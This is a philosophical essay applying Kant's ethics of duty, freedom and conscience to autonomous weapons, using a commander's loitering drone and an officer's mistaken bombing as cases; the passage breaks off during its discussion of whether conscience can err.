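# Kant on Conscience and Personal Duty, and the Case Against Letting Machines Decide to Kill

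## Kant's idea of duty and what an autonomous weapon is

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a German philosopher, held that moral duty binds only beings who can recognise a law and act on it, and that each such being answers to a conscience that judges only that being. Philosophers and lawyers have since used his ethics to argue against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They also draw on a later idea that some duties concern one's own conduct rather than how the world turns out. Kant never discussed such weapons, so these arguments depend heavily on how far an account of human conduct applies to a person who leaves a killing to a machine.

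Most of the difficulties appear in a single case. A commander activates a loitering drone, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area while it looks for something to attack. For an hour, it will search the area and attack anyone its software classifies as a combatant. The commander chose the place, the time and the weapon, but none of the people it will attack. Nobody will ask her to approve an attack, and she may never learn who died. Israel's Harpy, a similar weapon, can loiter for up to two and a half hours after launch, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), though it targets radar transmitters rather than people.

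### Maxims and the categorical imperative

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), uses "maxim" for the principle on which a person acts. He defines it only as the "subjective principle" of willing, the one a person really follows, which may reflect ignorance or inclination. In one of his examples, a man short of money resolves to borrow whenever he is in need and to promise repayment, though he knows he will never repay. Commentators usually infer from such examples that a maxim states what the person does, in what circumstances and for what end. On that reading, the commander's maxim might be: "When I have reports of enemy fighters in an area, I will send a drone to attack whoever its software classifies as a combatant, so as to clear the area without risking my own troops." This maxim belongs to the commander and includes the drone as her means.

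Maxims can be good or bad, and people learn which through commands of reason that Kant calls imperatives. A hypothetical imperative states what a person must do to achieve some end. In Kant's example, a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are equally good as instructions, since each reliably brings about its end. Anyone can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end. The categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, applies regardless of what a person wants. Kant thinks there is only one categorical imperative, though he states it in several ways.

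Kant's universal law formula requires a person to act only on a maxim that he could at the same time will as a law for everyone (4:421, the volume and page in the German Academy edition, which scholars use to cite Kant). One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by making a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man would get no loan. His plan works only if other people keep their word, so he is making an exception for himself.

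Kant writes that a maxim that fails this test is at fault because it cannot serve as a law for all, whatever disadvantage it may or may not bring to the agent or anyone else. His test is therefore narrower than the account in Ulgen (2017), *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which describes rules that pass it as "fundamentally beneficial to humankind" and explains what is wrong with stealing partly by the distrust and insecurity that would follow if stealing were morally correct. The prediction that the world would be more dangerous if every army flew such drones may be a good argument against them, but it is not an application of Kant's test.

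Kant sorts duties by how a maxim that violates them fails as a universal law. Nobody can even think of the false promise as a universal law without contradiction, and the duty it breaks is a perfect duty, which allows no exception for what a person would like. The maxim of a man who is doing well and resolves never to help anybody fails differently. A world in which everyone lived like that could exist, and Kant even grants that it might go better than one in which people chatter about sympathy and cheat when they can. But the man cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself. Helping others is an imperfect duty, which on the usual reading requires a person to care about others' welfare but leaves open when and how much to help. On the same reading, nobody may break a perfect duty to do more of what an imperfect one recommends. If sending the drone breaks a perfect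 duty, which is disputed, this matters for anyone who defends its use on the ground that it would save lives.

The humanity formula, at 4:429, requires people always to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never simply as a means. The word "simply" matters because the formula allows some ways of using people as means. A person who buys bread uses the baker as a means, but the baker has agreed to the sale and has his own reasons for it. The lender who hears a false promise cannot agree to the borrower's real plan, because the plan depends on the lender not knowing it.

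The humanity formula looks more promising for the drone than the universal law formula. A world in which every commander acts on the maxim above is unpleasant to imagine but contains no obvious contradiction. A hard-headed commander might even will such a world, accepting that drones would hunt her own soldiers too, as commanders have long accepted that the enemy also has artillery. Kant himself later relied mainly on the humanity formula. According to a note by the translator of the *Groundwork*, the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98) ties only the duty to help others to the universal law formula, and derives the other fifteen ethical duties it lists from the humanity formula.

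### The shopkeeper

A person can do what duty requires for some other reason. At 4:397 Kant describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that even an inexperienced customer, such as a child, pays no more than anyone else. Where trade is brisk, honest prices are also good business, so Kant sees no reason to conclude that the merchant acted on principle. His conduct conforms to duty, but acting from duty means doing what is right because it is right, and for Kant only that has moral worth. The philosopher David Velleman retells the story with two shopkeepers, one who gives correct change to attract customers and one who would rather shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden.

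A customer could not tell these two apart. Kant thought the difficulty went deeper, since a hidden fear of disgrace may influence even someone who seems to act on the moral law alone. The point applies fairly directly to weapons. However many trials a drone completed without attacking a civilian, its record would show only that its behaviour conforms to what duty requires of soldiers.

Part of Kant's reason for caring about the merchant's motive, even when the change is correct, is practical. In the preface he calls conformity to the moral law on any ground other than duty "contingent and precarious", because a motive that happens to produce lawful actions in some circumstances will produce unlawful ones in others. Self-interest keeps the merchant honest in a busy market but might not in an empty one. An engineer could answer that a well-tested machine has no self-interest to mislead it,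 which seems a fair point about reliability. But that answer doesn't address Kant's other claim, that moral worth lies in the principle someone acts on.

The example also limits how far a critic of autonomous weapons can rely on Kant. The merchant's action lacks moral worth, but it was not wrong. So even if a drone can never act from duty, it does not follow from this alone that the commander acts against duty when she sends it.

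### What makes a weapon autonomous

Weapons differ in how much they leave for a person to do. Some need a person to approve each attack, even if the software finds and tracks the target. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". Other weapons attack on their own while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop them. Weapons that run unsupervised, such as the commander's drone, leave the human "out of the loop".

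The most influential official definition, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the American policy directive on autonomy in weapons, divides weapons somewhat differently. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes supervised weapons, which an operator can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile can qualify as semi-autonomous even though nobody approves its last seconds of flight. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank is too general.

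By this test the drone is autonomous, because "combatants in this area" names a class of people and the software decides who belongs to it. The commander could instead have marked one truck and told the drone to wait until the road around it was clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, written before the 2023 directive, places loitering munitions of that kind outside the autonomous class, because a person designated the target in advance. The classification depends on who picks the target, even if the aircraft, the hour and the explosive are the same.

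Even so, the meaning of "select" is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who asks whether it means anything more than "detect". The Department's 2023 glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which does little to answer her question. In the drone case, selecting a target may mean only classifying someone as a combatant. The commander has ordered attacks on all combatants, so no further choice remains once the software has made that classification.

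Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, adds the condition that an autonomous weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what or whom it will attack and why. He wants to exclude merely automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The drone meets both his definition and the Department's. This uncertainty would probably trouble a Kantian most, because the commander cannot say whom she has decided to kill when she presses the switch.

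All of this wording could still change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the existing definitions updated, not replaced. Practice may change too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, reviewed by Bloomberg, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The same document says that a human initiates them at present, and the Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes as the doctrine anticipates, people would move from approving attacks to watching for the ones they ought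 to stop.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

In all these definitions, the word describes how much a weapon does without instruction from its operator. Kantian autonomy, by contrast, is the capacity of a will to give itself the moral law and to act on it. Kant calls it "the property the will has of being a law to itself" (4:440, in the translation Ulgen uses). An autonomous person in this sense is independent of desire and of fear of punishment, which has little to do with being left alone or doing as she pleases. The law she gives herself must be one that could hold for every rational being.

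A landmine explodes without anyone's approval and has no will. A soldier who must ask permission for every shot has as much Kantian autonomy as a general. An engineer can increase or reduce a weapon's autonomy by changing its software, but no one can do anything comparable to a will. Some official language has blurred this distinction. The British Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises as unrealistic. That definition is much stricter than the American one but less strict than Kant's, because a machine could understand what its commander wants without giving itself any law.

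Weapons that learn are harder to classify, because they may come to follow rules that nobody wrote. Ulgen allows that this can resemble a "machine will", but she denies that it is a will in Kant's sense, because the machine has no conception of freedom and cannot go against its rules except through malfunction or faulty programming. She asserts this more than she argues for it. There seems to be a better reason at 4:425, where Kant says that a principle drawn from the particular make-up of a creature can be a maxim for that creature but cannot be a law. Rules that a drone has extracted from its training data seem to be part of its make-up in this sense. Applying the passage to machines is a reconstruction, and it does not show that no machine could ever act on more than such rules. That depends on what a being must be like for duty to bind it.

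Confusing the two senses of "autonomous" can lead to bad arguments. One is that a drone, being autonomous, must answer for its own killings. Another is that there are no autonomous weapons to worry about, since no machine has Kantian autonomy. Keeping the senses apart leaves two questions. Can duty bind a machine? If not, may a person who is bound by duty hand it the decision to kill? Answering no to the first question does not by itself require answering no to the second. People leave many tasks to things that have no duties, such as door locks and traffic lights, usually without doing anything wrong. Anyone who wants to forbid a commander from giving a machine a decision she would otherwise make herself needs a further premise about killing, and has to show whether it comes from Kant or from somewhere else.

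## What a being must be like to be bound by duty

Kant never listed the conditions a being must meet for duty to bind it, so they have to be reconstructed from several of his books. They would include the ability to act on an idea of a law, the ability to fall short of that law, freedom, a feeling of respect for the law, and being open to credit or blame for one's acts. Kant wrote about rational beings in general and allowed for nonhuman ones, such as angels, so a machine doesn't fail his conditions merely because it isn't human.

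### Acting on the idea of a law

Kant writes at 4:412 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. He calls this ability a will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of it. The commander about to activate her drone knows a rule against attacking civilians, and the rule can affect what she does because she knows it. She can ask whether it covers a farmer who carries ammunition for one side, and she can also ignore it. In the preface (4:387–388), Kant has already distinguished the laws by which everything happens from those by which everything ought to happen but often does not.

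In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* (2022), Benossi and Bernecker find it implausible that a robot acts on its representation of a rule. They think it more likely that the robot follows the rule blindly, much as animals follow instinct. That description fits a program that fires when a number passes a threshold. It fits less well a system that reads a written instruction, works out whether it covers a new case, and behaves differently when the wording changes. Such a system seems to represent the rule in some sense. But Kant also requires that a being take the law to have authority over it, and for the system the instruction may be only one more input.

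Greater intelligence alone would not bind a being to duty. Geismann (2020), in *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy*, cites a passage in Kant's book on religion (6:26) where Kant allows that the most rational being in the world might still need its inclinations to move it. Such a being could calculate the greatest sum of satisfactions and the best means to them, but its reason would never set the final aim. Geismann compares reason in this role to a stage director, because it arranges desires that come from elsewhere. Rueger (2020), in *Kant on Feelings, Sensations and the Gap Between Rationality and Morality*, reconstructs an argument from the *Critique of Judgement* that if pleasure were merely a sensation, people would be rational but not moral beings, and nobody could blame them for pursuing pleasure. Likewise, a drone could plan its searches brilliantly and still be outside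 morality altogether.

### Why a perfect will has no "ought"

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (the title of an older translation of the *Groundwork*), Kant says that "ought" is out of place for a holy will (4:414), because such a will already wants only what the moral law requires. Duty binds only beings that can fail to do it. People can fail because they have desires that conflict with the law, so the same law is a command for them.

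A drone built so that it could not attack a civilian would never break that rule, but according to Schönecker (2022), in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings*, it would not have a holy will. A holy being wills the good for the sake of the law. Schönecker argues that a computer has no will at all, because willing is always about something and a computer's states are not, though he admits that philosophers dispute this.

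Benossi and Bernecker deny, for a different reason, that robots are like angels. A self-driving car can face a conflict between protecting human life and a lower-level rule such as keeping its passengers comfortable. They conclude that a robot, if it were a moral agent at all, would resemble a human being and would have to be receptive to duty. The drone might similarly have to weigh its rule about civilians against a rule about finishing before its fuel runs out. But a conflict between rules is not a temptation. If the software gives too much weight to the fuel rule, the engineers have made a mistake, and it is far from clear that the drone has done something it ought not to have done.

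### Persons, things and freedom

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:223), Kant defines a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him. To impute an act to someone is to judge that he is its author, so any praise or blame for it belongs to him. Nothing can be imputed to a thing, such as a storm that sinks a fishing boat. If the drone is also a thing, blaming it for a death makes as little sense as blaming the storm, and any blame has to fall on a person.

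Kant adds at 6:227 that an author, in the relevant sense, is a free cause. He accepts that animals can bring about what they desire, but he thinks their impulses determine their choices, while human desires only influence choices. According to lecture notes that Geismann quotes, animals have a will, but it belongs to nature, not to them.

People often call themselves free when nobody is forcing them, and a drone flying without a pilot is free in a similar sense because nobody is steering it. Kant thought a person needs more than this kind of freedom to have duties or deserve blame, and he used machines to explain why.

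### The turnspit and the thinking automaton

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant asks how the moral law can imply that a man could have left a theft undone if earlier causes made it inevitable. Some philosophers answered that the man is free as long as the causes of his act lie within him, in his own thoughts and desires. Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge" (5:96), because a projectile would then be free while it flies, and so would a clock that moves its own hands.

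Kant's reason is that an inner cause has causes of its own. The thief's desire came from earlier states, which came from still earlier ones, and by the time he acts he can no longer change any of them. At 5:97 Kant concludes that if people had only this sort of freedom, they would be no freer than a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up.

Kant's comparison with a turnspit applies to minds as well as machines. He uses "mechanism of nature" to mean any series of events in which each follows necessarily from the one before, whether or not the parts are material. He borrows from Leibniz the idea of a spiritual automaton, which is driven by ideas rather than matter. A person whose every thought followed necessarily from the last would be no freer than a turnspit, however clever the thoughts were.

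Kant uses the lifelike automata of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson to answer a theological worry. If God created human beings and everything about them, God seems to be the real cause of what they do. Kant agrees that this would follow if people, as they are in themselves, existed in time. They would be puppets, or automata like Vaucanson's, built and wound up by the "Supreme Artist" (5:101). Self-consciousness would make such a being a thinking automaton, but it would still be deluded in taking its spontaneity for freedom, because the ultimate cause of its acts would lie in "a foreign hand".

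Kant's argument in these passages applies to any being whose acts are wholly determined by earlier causes, even one that thinks and is aware of itself, so an engineer cannot answer it by pointing out how much machines have improved since 1788.

### The argument that duty cannot bind a machine

Kant used machines to make a point about people, and he did not ask whether anyone could build a moral one. A critic of machine agency can still construct an argument from what he wrote:

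1. Duty can bind a being only if the being is free in Kant's full sense, so that its acts do not have their ultimate source in earlier causes beyond its control.
2. If earlier causes fix everything a being does, the being is not free in that sense.
3. Earlier causes fix everything a machine does.
4. Therefore duty cannot bind a machine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them.

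Many philosophers today would reject premise 1. They are compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. On one common version, a person is responsible when she can understand reasons and adjust her conduct to them. Kant would call this the same old subterfuge. A compatibilist would reply that nobody has or needs the kind of freedom Kant demands.

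Benossi and Bernecker also raise a doubt about premise 1, using a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has secretly installed a device that can change Jones's decision. Jones decides to kill Smith on his own, so Black never uses it. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible even though he could not have avoided killing Smith. Benossi and Bernecker infer that a robot without freedom might be responsible too. This inference seems hasty, since Jones appears responsible because he made the decision himself, without interference from the device. A machine that chooses by a process its engineers designed seems more like a Jones whose decision the device had changed. Frankfurt's case casts doubt on the idea that responsibility requires being able to act otherwise, but Kant's objection to the turnspit is about where its motion comes from.

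Adding chance to the machine, perhaps with a quantum random number generator, would not bring it closer to Kantian autonomy. Someone could attack premise 3 this way, since earlier causes would no longer fix everything the machine does, but a random event is no more autonomous than a determined one. Learning its rules from data would not help either. For Benossi and Bernecker, a moral law would come from an "alien hand", their translation of Kant's phrase about the automaton, whether engineers wired it in or the machine learned it through training.

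Kant would not accept premise 2 as it stands. He thinks that human acts, as events observed in time, always follow from earlier causes. He says that if we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. He can say both because he distinguishes a person as an appearance, or as experienced, from the same person as a thing in itself, to which time and natural causes do not apply. For Kant, premise 2 holds only if the being has no existence beyond what appears.

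### If brains are mechanisms too

The main objection to the argument is that the commander's brain is also a mechanism. Its state at any moment follows from its state just before and the signals from her eyes and ears. If being a mechanism keeps the drone from being bound by duty, the same should be true of her. A Kantian can reply that she is also a thing in itself, but then he has to explain why the drone is not. Observation can't settle this, because on Kant's theory nobody can observe things in themselves.

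Kant's account of freedom suggests that being built by people does not by itself exempt the drone from duty. When he deals with the worry about God, he says that the fact that human beings are creatures "cannot make the slightest difference" to their freedom, because God creates them as things in themselves and does not create their acts in time. An engineer, unlike God, works in time and arranges the mechanism that produces the drone's behaviour. But parents and teachers also work in time, and a thorough upbringing does not make the adult a puppet. Kant discusses children who seem to be born villains and turn out badly despite a good education. He observes that people still hold them responsible, and that the children themselves find the reproaches justified. So for Kant, a history that explains what someone is like does not show that duty fails to bind him.

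According to Kant, the commander is entitled to think that she is free because she is aware of the moral law. In a note to the preface, he says that freedom makes the moral law possible, while the moral law lets people know that they are free. If the commander recognises that she ought not to send the drone, she knows that she can refuse. Nobody else can check this evidence by examining her. She assumes that her soldiers have the same awareness, as everyone does with other people. Schönecker quotes a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant says that we cannot meet a thinking being in outer experience, and that we represent other things as thinking only by transferring our own consciousness to them. The passage gives no rule for deciding when this transfer is justified.

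Kant admits that his solution is very difficult and "scarcely susceptible of a lucid exposition", but asks whether anyone has a better one. Readers who do not accept things in themselves are left to say either that freedom is compatible with determinism or that nobody is free. On either view, the fact that earlier causes determine what a machine does is not enough to distinguish it from the commander, so these readers would have to look for some other difference.

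### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant also has a reply that needs less metaphysics. At 4:448 he argues that a being which cannot act except under the idea of its own freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. The laws that go with freedom hold for it just as if someone had proved its freedom in theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* similarly describes the underlying doctrine as the claim that we must regard a rational will as free, in the sense that it is the author of the law that binds it. Part of Kant's reasoning is that nobody can regard a judgement as her own while believing that an outside impulse produced it.

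Suppose a neuroscientist shows the commander a forecast that she will activate the drone at noon. The forecast may well be correct, but she can't learn from it whether she ought to activate the drone. She still has to decide, and she can't do that by waiting to see what her brain does. Geismann cites a related remark in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A803/B831), where Kant says that whether nature ultimately determines reason is a speculative question, which we can set aside when we only want to know what to do.

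This reply also seems to allow, at least in principle, that duty could bind an artificial reasoner. Kant's claim covers every rational being with a will, and he doesn't say what such a being must be made of. If a machine deliberated about what it ought to do, and could not treat its own conclusion as a mere output, the law would bind it for the same reason it binds the commander. Her drone does nothing like this, since it only sorts shapes into classes and never considers whether to attack the people it has classified. A more capable system might write pages of moral deliberation and add that it could have chosen otherwise. Those pages would be weak evidence that it had an idea of its own freedom, because a system trained on human writing could produce them without one.

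The two books are also hard to reconcile. The thinking automaton is conscious of its own spontaneity, so it presumably acts under the idea of freedom, and by the argument at 4:448 duty should bind it. But according to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, it is deluded about its freedom, and no moral law is possible without real freedom. Scholars disagree about how far Kant changed his mind between the two works. In the later one, he relies on a person's consciousness of the moral law, which he calls a "fact of reason", instead of trying to derive the law from freedom. For an artificial reasoner, the question would then be whether it is aware of being under an obligation, and some Kantians think this awareness requires feeling.

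### Whether duty requires feeling

For Kant, respect is the feeling that goes with recognising a law as binding on oneself. It is partly painful, because it checks a person's self-love. At 6:399 he lists four such dispositions, one of them conscience, and says that nobody can have a duty to acquire them, because anyone who lacked them could not make sense of duty.

Schönecker uses this point to argue against artificial practical reason. People work out what the moral law commands by reasoning, as when they test a maxim, but he thinks they need the feeling of respect to know that it binds them. A computer has no feelings, so it has no respect and cannot understand the categorical imperative as binding on it, even if it always reaches the right verdict. It can therefore never act from duty, though what it does may conform to duty.

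*Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* rejects Schönecker's reading of Kant. According to this paper, reason itself recognises that the law is valid, and respect is the effect of that recognition on a being with feelings. Kant's wording leaves room for the dispute because, as Ware (2014) notes, he insists both that moral motivation must come from a feeling of respect and that acting from respect is simply recognising the law's authority. If reason recognises the law's validity, a being without feelings might know that the law binds it, though it might still need a feeling to move it to act, as human beings do. But a holy will acts well without respect, so Kant cannot have thought that every moral will needs the feeling. Schönecker concedes that it is hard to explain how a holy will acts.

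Everyday judgements about responsibility do not clearly support his view either. Benossi and Bernecker observe that psychopaths, who have impaired emotions, may still be responsible for what they do, while babies have normal emotions and are not responsible. They still think that a robot able to stray from the moral law would need something like Kant's moral feelings, because the law affects such beings through these feelings.

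A functionalist has a more direct answer to Schönecker. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Respect might be the state that registers a conflict between a plan and the moral law, weakens the desires behind the plan, and stops the person from carrying it out. On this account, a machine with a state that played that role would have respect. Schönecker accepts something like this about thinking. He suspects that thinking may require only combining content, which a computer's control unit could do without being aware of itself. He does not accept it about feeling, because a feeling has to be felt by someone.

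He uses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary to show that feelings involve more than a role. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, complete knowledge of how a state works leaves something out. Functionalists often reply that Mary gains a new ability, such as imagining red, but learns no new fact. Jackson later gave up his original conclusion.

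Even if the story works, it does not prove that a computer could never feel anything. Schönecker grants that if minds evolved out of matter, one might also arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with even a single cell, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This estimate depends heavily on how closely complexity and consciousness are related, but we can doubt that a target classifier feels respect for the moral law without settling that question. Even if the functionalist were right about feeling, that would not be enough to show that a machine can be bound by duty, since a state with exactly the right functional role could still be part of Kant's thinking automaton.

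### Human will, machine will and tools

In her 2017 paper, Ulgen distinguishes people from machines mostly by their abilities. The human will develops through character and experience, and copes with new situations that no rule covers. Machines, she argues, cannot choose between degrees of right and wrong, and moral dilemmas never burden them. She grants that drones in a swarm might develop principles to avoid hitting each other. This would imitate the social side of autonomy, but only among machines.

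Some of this is out of date, because systems built since 2017 handle many situations for which nobody wrote a rule. A critic who relied on that contrast would have to concede a little more with each new model. The contrast was never really Kant's either, since a very adaptable being could still be one whose reason merely serves its inclinations, as at 6:26. Ulgen's remark about dilemmas is closer to Kant's view, because a dilemma can trouble only someone who recognises both claims as binding.

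Ulgen also notes that Kant cares more about the capacity for rationality than its actual use, so people who act irrationally are still persons. She considers whether a machine's potential for rational thought might therefore be enough, but finds this too low a standard for predicting how it would behave in practice. Infants would not yet be persons if duty and personhood required a fully working capacity, but if mere potential were enough, someone could claim it for a machine that engineers might one day improve. Benossi and Bernecker reply that robots lack even what animals have, which is preferences that nobody programmed into them. They could add that an infant's reason develops from what the child already is, though it seems less certain than they suggest that a learning machine is so different.

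*Kantian deontology for AI* (2025), by Sanwoolu, argues that developers can align AI with Kantian principles even if it is not a moral agent. If that is right, developers could build a machine whose conduct conforms to duty without the machine being bound by duty.

A machine may not even be heteronomous in the full sense. A heteronomous will takes its principle from something other than its own lawgiving, such as a desire. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, applies the word to AI whose actions a human being determines from outside. Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, at first also calls AI heteronomous because it works only with hypothetical imperatives. He then points out that a person who follows a hypothetical imperative may have freely chosen to do so, while AI does not seem to choose between hypothetical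 and categorical imperatives at all. He tentatively concludes that AI is heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as a tool of beings who set ends.

The suggestion fits the drone. A commander who attacks a village out of hatred acts heteronomously, but duty still binds her, and others can blame her because she could have acted on a better principle. The drone has no principle it could replace with a better one, and the aim of clearing the area was the commander's.

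## Conscience as an inner court

The aim of clearing the area belongs to the drone's commander, and on Kant's account she must also judge herself for how she pursues it. For Kant, conscience is a person's practical reason judging that person, and he pictures it as an inner court. English speakers often use the word more broadly, for someone's whole sense of right and wrong. Timmermann (2010), in *Kant despre conștiință, datorie ”indirectă” și eroare morală*, the Romanian translation of a 2006 article, stresses that for Kant the moral standards come from practical reason and conscience only holds the person to them. This may be why Kant barely mentions conscience in the *Groundwork*, where he seeks the supreme principle of morality, and discusses it at length only in the 1790s.

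Suppose an informant tells an officer that a mortar crew is sleeping in a farmhouse. The crew has shelled the officer's troops for two days, so he sends an aircraft to bomb the house that night. In the morning he learns that the crew had already left and that the bomb killed a farmer and his two sons. Nobody has accused the officer of anything, but he goes over what he did.

### The law, the deed and the verdict

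Kahn's short book *Kant's Theory of Conscience* sets out the procedure Kant describes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:437–438). Understanding supplies the law. Judgement decides whether an act falling under this law has taken place, and imputes it to the person. Reason then acquits or condemns.

The law in the officer's case forbids killing people who take no part in the fighting, and presumably requires him to find out who is in a house before he bombs it. He then has to decide whether the deed is his. He gave the order, nobody forced him to, and he knew what the bomb would do to anyone inside. If a rival had forged the order in his name, the farmer would still have died, but the officer would have no deed of his own to judge.

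Kant says that in this court a person's thoughts "accuse or excuse one another". In a private note from the 1770s, which Kahn also quotes, the power of judgement acts as both prosecutor and advocate. The officer accuses himself by remembering that this informant had been wrong before, and that he could have sent a surveillance drone over the house but did not ask for one. In his defence, the mortar had wounded four of his soldiers and might have fired again before dawn. He may add that he was exhausted, but Kant doubts that such excuses work. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:98), a man presents his offence as unintentional, or blames his bad habits, but his advocate cannot silence the prosecutor within him as long as he knows that he had the use of his freedom at the time.

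The court can return only two verdicts, guilty or innocent. A guilty verdict hurts, and Kant writes of the "bites" of conscience. An innocent verdict brings no joy, only a comfort that Kant calls "merely negative (relief from preceding anxiety)" (6:440). An officer who acquits himself has escaped a danger but earned no credit. Some student notes from Kant's lectures mention an "inner joy" at good actions, but Kahn (2015), in a paper also called *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, suggests that this joy may be negative too.

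Commentators disagree about whether conscience is itself a feeling. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks it is. Kahn replies in his book that Kant calls conscience an intellectual disposition and says only that it causes feelings. Eldem, in *Kant's Conception of Conscience*, thinks it includes both intellect and feeling, and identifies its distinctive feeling as awe, which Kant defines as respect coupled with fear. On this view, the officer fears finding himself guilty.

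Kant sets no time limit on these proceedings, so the officer could convict himself over the same order for as long as he remembers it. At 6:305, Kant recommends that officials swear at the end of each year that they have done their duty, instead of swearing at the start that they will. Kahn explains that someone who only promises can later blame unforeseen difficulties, which is harder when swearing about a year that is over.

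Kant also describes a warning conscience, which comes before the act. Eldem finds a similar distinction in the lecture notes of Johann Friedrich Vigilantius (1793–94), between an examining conscience, which concerns what a person is doing or about to do, and a judging conscience, which concerns what he has done. According to the same notes, a person can quiet a nagging conscience only by repairing the wrong, not by tormenting himself. If the officer finds himself guilty, he might report the error and make sure the farmer's family gets help.

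### Accused and judge in one person

Kant says at 6:438 that it is absurd to think of the accused and the judge in the court of conscience as one and the same person, since "the prosecutor would always lose". He concludes that a person has to think of the judge as someone other than himself. A footnote describes a "doubled self", one part of which stands trembling before the court while the other holds the office of judge by innate authority.

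*The Duty of Self-Knowledge* (Ware, 2009) identifies the two parts as a person's empirical and intelligible natures, that is, the person as he appears and as a thing in itself. In practice, Ware says, a person experiences the judge as who he ought to be and the defendant as who he is. A reader who does not believe in things in themselves can still accept this description. The officer can ask what a better officer would have done that night and find that he did less.

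How someone imagines the judge affects how he defends himself. Ware cites a passage in Kant's book on religion (6:77) where Kant writes that a person who pictures an outside judge will plead human frailty, or try to soften him with remorse and prayers. If he puts himself before the judge within him, he will judge himself sternly, because "he cannot bribe his reason". An officer preparing for a board of inquiry looks for answers that will satisfy the board, but he has no board to satisfy when he asks himself whether he should have sent the drone. Kant allows a believer to picture the judge as God, but according to the Vigilantius notes, a person with moral principles has a conscience whether or not he believes in God.

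Dividing the self into judge and defendant explains how a person can condemn himself, but not why the judge should know more than the defendant. Both depend on the same memory, and the defendant supplies all the evidence.

### No duty to acquire a conscience

Conscience is one of the four dispositions that Kant says nobody can have a duty to acquire, since a being without them could not make sense of duty. Timmermann finds another reason at 6:400, where Kant claims that every human being, as a moral being, has a conscience from the start and so cannot acquire one. When people say that a ruthless man has no conscience, Kant thinks they can only mean that he pays no attention to its verdicts.

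In a note, Timmermann imagines a creature that really has no conscience. It might still work out in the abstract which acts are right, but it would never connect the answer to itself as the one who has to act on it. Whether engineers could build that connection into a machine is a separate question.

Kant holds that a person has only an indirect duty to cultivate his conscience and learn to listen to it (6:401). On Timmermann's reading, this makes cultivating conscience a means to doing one's duty, with no moral worth of its own. For example, an officer's habit of reviewing every strike he orders is useful because it makes him more likely to take care over the next one.

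Kant also denies that there is a duty to obey conscience. If there were, a person would need a second conscience to judge whether he had obeyed the first. Kahn's paper explains that if the officer's conscience would condemn him for not checking the house, he has one duty, to check it, and no additional duty to obey his conscience.

### What conscience cannot get wrong

Kant twice calls an erring conscience an "absurdity", in a 1791 essay on attempts to justify God's ways (8:268) and in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:401). His claim is much narrower than it sounds. Taken at face value, it would be plainly false, since people have done terrible things with an easy conscience. The claim depends on distinguishing a first-order judgement about whether an act is right from a second-order judgement about whether one has properly made that first judgement.

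Kant accepts that first-order judgements can be wrong. The officer judged that he was permitted to bomb the house, and he may have been mistaken about the law, the informant or the people inside. But according to 6:401, he cannot be mistaken about whether he put the question to his practical reason at all. The 1791 essay gives a slightly different account of this certainty, in which a person can be wrong in believing that he is right, but not about whether he really believes it or is only pretending.

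Kant argues briefly at 6:401 that if someone could be mistaken about whether he had submitted the matter to practical reason, he would have made no practical judgement at all, and there would be nothing to be true or false. The thought seems to be that judging what one ought to do is a conscious act, like making a promise. As Ware puts it, nobody can critically assess his duties unconsciously.

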